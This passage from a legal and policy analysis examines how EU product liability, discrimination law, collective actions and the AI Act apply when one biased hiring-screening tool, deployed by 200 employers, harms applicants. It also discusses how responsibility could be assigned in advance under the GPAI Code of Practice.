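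However, the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Under one of its recitals, discrimination and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not cover a lost interview, however good the applicant's evidence is.

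The directive matters more for fleets that can injure people. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same diagnostic tool, and at each one it misses 360 tumours a year where a sound version would miss 350. A patient could prove the defect fairly easily. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that if products in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without examining it. This reasoning seems to apply even more clearly to identical copies of software.

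The patient would also have help with causation, since a court must presume it when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, though, and might do so with the fleet's figures. These combine the hospitals' data and reveal the harm, but they also show that 350 of the 360 misses would have happened anyway, which the manufacturer could use against each patient who sues.

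#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more kinds of damage. One of the Commission's examples was discrimination in recruitment. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has since complained that the EU is neglecting AI liability, and Uuk reports that other members have proposed new liability provisions.

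The withdrawn directive would probably not have rescued the Lyon applicant. The presumption required the influence to be reasonably likely, and the chance that the bias changed her result is about 3%. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adds that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, and argues that this gave companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. An employer whose recruiter approved each rejection might have escaped the directive because of the oversight that was supposed to protect applicants.

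#### Running the applications again

Her best evidence would come from running the old applications through the corrected tool to see whose results change. She cannot do this herself, but the provider could. The comparison would be imperfect, since the correction may alter other scores too, but it would give each person something close to an answer instead of a 3% chance.

Identifying the people harmed by a biased hiring system depends on somebody keeping the applications and the old software. The logs that employers must keep may contain only scores, and data protection law gives employers reason to delete CVs they no longer need. By the time anyone finds the bias, the records that could identify its victims may be gone. A data preservation order, of the kind the AI Office can make, would be most valuable here.

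### All 2,000 together

Discrimination law is better suited to harm done to a group than any AI legislation is. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers recruitment and prohibits apparently neutral criteria that would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them objectively. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

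The words "would put" help an applicant because she can rely on evidence from beyond one employer's results. The Lyon employer's own figures could easily be due to chance. But it uses the same software as 199 others, so evidence from the fleet, or from a test with paired CVs, is also evidence about the criterion it applied. The employer would then have to explain why it needed a tool that treats equally qualified people differently, which would be difficult if a corrected version were available.

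It is uncertain whether a gap of two percentage points is big enough. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a UK rule on unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition in dispute. The Court of Justice thought this was not, on the face of it, a considerable difference, but added that a smaller disparity could also count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. The screening tool's gap is much smaller than 8.5 points but very constant. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the Court said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. On balance, *CHEZ* favours the applicants, but no judgment of the Court deals with a difference this small.

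They also have to obtain the evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. An equality body is in a better position because it can request documents under the AI Act. A 2024 directive on equality bodies also requires Member States to give them some power to act in court, either for victims or in their own name. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court found discrimination without any identified victim after a Belgian employer said publicly that he would not recruit immigrants. An equality body might therefore be able to establish that the tool discriminates even if nobody can name the 2,000.

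#### Who would get the money

The applicants' losses are easier to estimate in total than one by one. Suppose an interview gives an applicant a one-in-ten chance of a job worth €40,000 to her, which makes the interview worth €4,000. The 2,000 lost interviews are then worth €8 million, or about €111 for each of the 72,000 minority applicants the tool rejected, which is too little for any of them to sue over.

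A court that awards damages case by case can easily miss the right total. The employers pay nothing if each applicant has to prove that the bias changed her result, but they pay €72 million if every rejected minority applicant gets €1,000 for having faced a biased procedure.

The second outcome has some support in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case in which the Court of Justice accepted that applicants who would not have got the job anyway could receive compensation, within a limit such as three months' salary. But it remains unclear whether everyone who went through a slightly biased procedure has a claim. Applicants may also miss the deadline. Germany generally requires them to claim within two months of the rejection, but the figures that reveal the bias may take a year to collect. In *Bulicke* (2010), the Court accepted this time limit, provided that it does not start so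 early that claiming becomes practically impossible.

#### Collective actions

The AI Act is now one of the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. Article 110 added it to the list in Directive (EU) 2020/1828, and the Digital Omnibus brought that change into effect in July 2026. An organisation approved by a Member State can ask a court to stop an infringement without proving that any individual suffered a loss.

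That directive protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. A loan applicant is clearly a consumer, but a job applicant probably is not. If 200 banks used the same biased credit-scoring tool, a consumer organisation could go to court for all their customers. Job applicants facing a biased hiring tool would have to rely on national rules for group claims in discrimination cases, which vary.

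The claims so far are all against the employers, who did not design the tool. In the United States, a rejected applicant named Derek Mobley sued the provider Workday directly, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him at more than a hundred employers. In 2024 a federal court let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age discrimination claims together. The court had not decided whether the software was biased. The European applicants lack a comparable single claim against the one company that dealt with all the employers.

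### Many hands

In the screening example, a dozen kinds of people contributed to the rejection of 2,000 qualified people, but none of them decided on that result. Among them, an engineer chose the training data, a product manager approved a test that found nothing alarming, 200 personnel departments bought the tool, and 200 recruiters let its rejections stand.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this "problem of many hands" in computing in 1996. Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to the AI Act's division of duties between model providers, system providers and deployers. They accept that the Act recognises the problem in principle, since it gives each role its own obligations. But they object that companies further down the chain have to manage risks based on what those further up tell them, and may lack the technical means to monitor or override an agent, so a company can be formally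 responsible for something it cannot control.

This fits the three products built on one model better than it fits the screening tool, where the many hands are mainly inside the provider. The engineer, the product manager and the compliance officer may each assume that comparing customers' results is someone else's job.

### The recruiter who takes the blame

When responsibility for a harm is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for an accident they had little control over. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Melanie Fink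 uses a similar term, "liability sponge", for the human overseers that Article 14 requires.

The results were uneven after a later accident, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they watch an automated system.

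The recruiter in Lyon would have a much better defence than Vasquez, because even perfect attention would not have revealed the bias. She might still find it hard to defend herself, because her employer can point out that she had training, authority and an override button, and that she let 360 rejections stand. The provider can say the same about the recruiters at all 200 employers. If each complaint comes up separately, each looks like one recruiter's lapse.

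The recruiter who oversees the system is unlikely to pay a fine or damages. Article 99 fines apply to operators, meaning companies and public bodies such as providers and deployers, and an employee who oversees a system is not an operator. Discrimination claims are usually against the employer too. She could still face discipline or lose her job, and nothing in the AI Act specifically protects her.

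The greater danger may be to the applicants. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Green was writing about governments, but a company could use the same excuse. An authority should not accept it in the screening case, because the provider must still manage risk and monitor the system even if a recruiter signs off on its decisions or can override them.

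### Naming someone in advance

One response to the problem of many hands is to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does this in its Measure 8.1, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department for digital policy, lists four responsibilities that a developer must define and allocate. It must describe the allocation in the safety framework that the code requires. Applied to the screening provider, they might look like this:

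| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What that person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of the screening product | Correct the tool if rejection rates for comparable groups diverge |
| Support and monitoring | A data analyst | Collect totals from employers and compare them every quarter |
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Check that the comparison happens and that someone acts on it |
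| Risk assurance | An internal or outside auditor | Test independently whether the figures are right |

Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give these people adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. In a fleet, access to information matters most. An analyst responsible for monitoring who cannot get figures from customers is in much the same position as the recruiter in Lyon. Measure 8.3 also requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture, which is harder to check.

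A weaker version of this rule already applies to high-risk systems. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, including for post-market monitoring. The screening provider must therefore assign monitoring to someone. But the article does not separate the person who owns a risk from the person who checks the work, or mention comparisons across deployers.

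A similar rule would suit the screening provider, and the Commission may be able to encourage it without new legislation. The voluntary template for monitoring plans, due by September 2027, could include a line for the name of the person who compares results across all deployers. If the bias later came to light, people would know whom to ask. A small provider could give one person several of the roles, as long as someone else did the checking.

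However, there is little evidence that naming people prevents harm. DG CNECT's report interprets the measure, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist, but it doesn't test whether the measure works. A company could also shift the blame from the recruiter to a more senior "risk owner", who would become the new crumple zone. Measure 8.2 guards against this, because a person with a budget, data and the power to change the product has a fair chance of preventing the harm.

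The rule would be less effective for other fleets. If 200 employers have each become the provider of a repurposed office agent, the rule would produce 200 risk owners, each responsible for one deployment. A model developer that follows the code already has a risk owner, but that person is responsible for systemic risks such as loss of control. They would probably not hear about a slight bias in the hiring tools that other companies build on the developer's model.

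### The case against more duties

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Digital Omnibus largely cosmetic because it postponed the deadlines without fixing the design. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack one 17 months later. She also objects that one set of "horizontal" standards has to serve sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, and that too few bodies are qualified to do outside assessments.

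She doubts that complicated rules protect people's rights at all, and does not argue that companies' convenience should come first. Authorities apply such rules inconsistently, and companies with enough lawyers, money and time can get around them. On this view, a new "fleet oversight" duty would just add more paperwork. Large providers would satisfy it with a document, while a start-up with three customers would struggle to work out whether its systems counted as a fleet.

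Raposo praises the Omnibus for banning AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, because there the legislature identified "a specific, demonstrable problem" and fixed it. She does not discuss fleets or human oversight, and most of her examples concern assessments and standards rather than what happens after a sale, but her criticism still suggests a good test for fleet rules, which is whether they address a problem of that kind. A general duty to oversee fleets would fail this test, but a rule that providers of hiring systems with more than, say, 20 customers must compare rejection rates once a year might pass it. Such a rule would also remove some of the present uncertainty about what monitoring means.

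Simplifying the rules and improving oversight are also compatible. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a focus group, favours clearer rules with fewer overlaps. It says that simplification in many sectors should include updating the provisions on human oversight, a point that came up repeatedly in the interviews. Clarifying whether each of 200 employers must look for bias, or only the provider, would save most of them work.

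### Keeping responsibility with the manufacturer

That points to the older product-law principle of holding the manufacturer responsible. The screening provider can correct all 200 copies with one change and see results that no employer sees. It can also spread the cost of monitoring or insurance over every sale. Adding duties for overseers would not provide any of these advantages.

Strong liability would also offset the manufacturer's incentive not to look for faults. If the manufacturer had to compensate the applicants whether or not it had looked, finding the bias early would be cheaper.

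There are good reasons not to make the provider answer for everything. The employer decides whether to turn on a filter for career gaps, where to set the threshold and whether anyone reads the borderline cases. If the provider always paid, employers would have less reason to choose carefully. Applicants also deal with the employer and may not know who supplied its software. Discrimination law therefore has good reason to let them claim against the employer, which can then try to recover the money under its contract with the provider.

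Whether that works depends on the contract. A provider with 200 small customers can often insist on limiting its liability to a year's fees. The employer would then bear most of the cost of a fault that it could neither see nor correct, and the provider would have little financial reason to find the next one. Liability rules could prevent this by giving applicants, or employers who have compensated them, a claim against the provider that a contract cannot exclude or limit. The new Product Liability Directive already gives injured people such a claim against manufacturers.

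### The fourth premise

The fourth premise of the argument for a gap was that penalties and liability law do not reliably hold anyone responsible after the harm. On penalties, the premise is wrong in principle about the screening tool, because the Act identifies the provider as the company to fine, sets a substantial maximum and does not require the authority to identify any victim. In practice, the authority first has to discover the problem, and neither the complaints system nor current staffing makes that likely. The premise is also wrong about a recruitment agency that runs its own agents, because one company is the provider, deployer and record-keeper.

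The premise is largely right about compensation. The applicants have a plausible discrimination claim, but it is against 200 employers, depends on figures those employers do not have, and may reach a court after the deadline. No EU legislation clearly gives them a claim against the provider. Patients and borrowers are better off, because product liability covers patients' injuries and consumer organisations can sue on borrowers' behalf.

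The premise holds almost completely when several companies build products on one model. Each provider can answer only for its own tool, the model's developer has few duties concerning a slight bias, and no court or authority has a reason to add the cases together.
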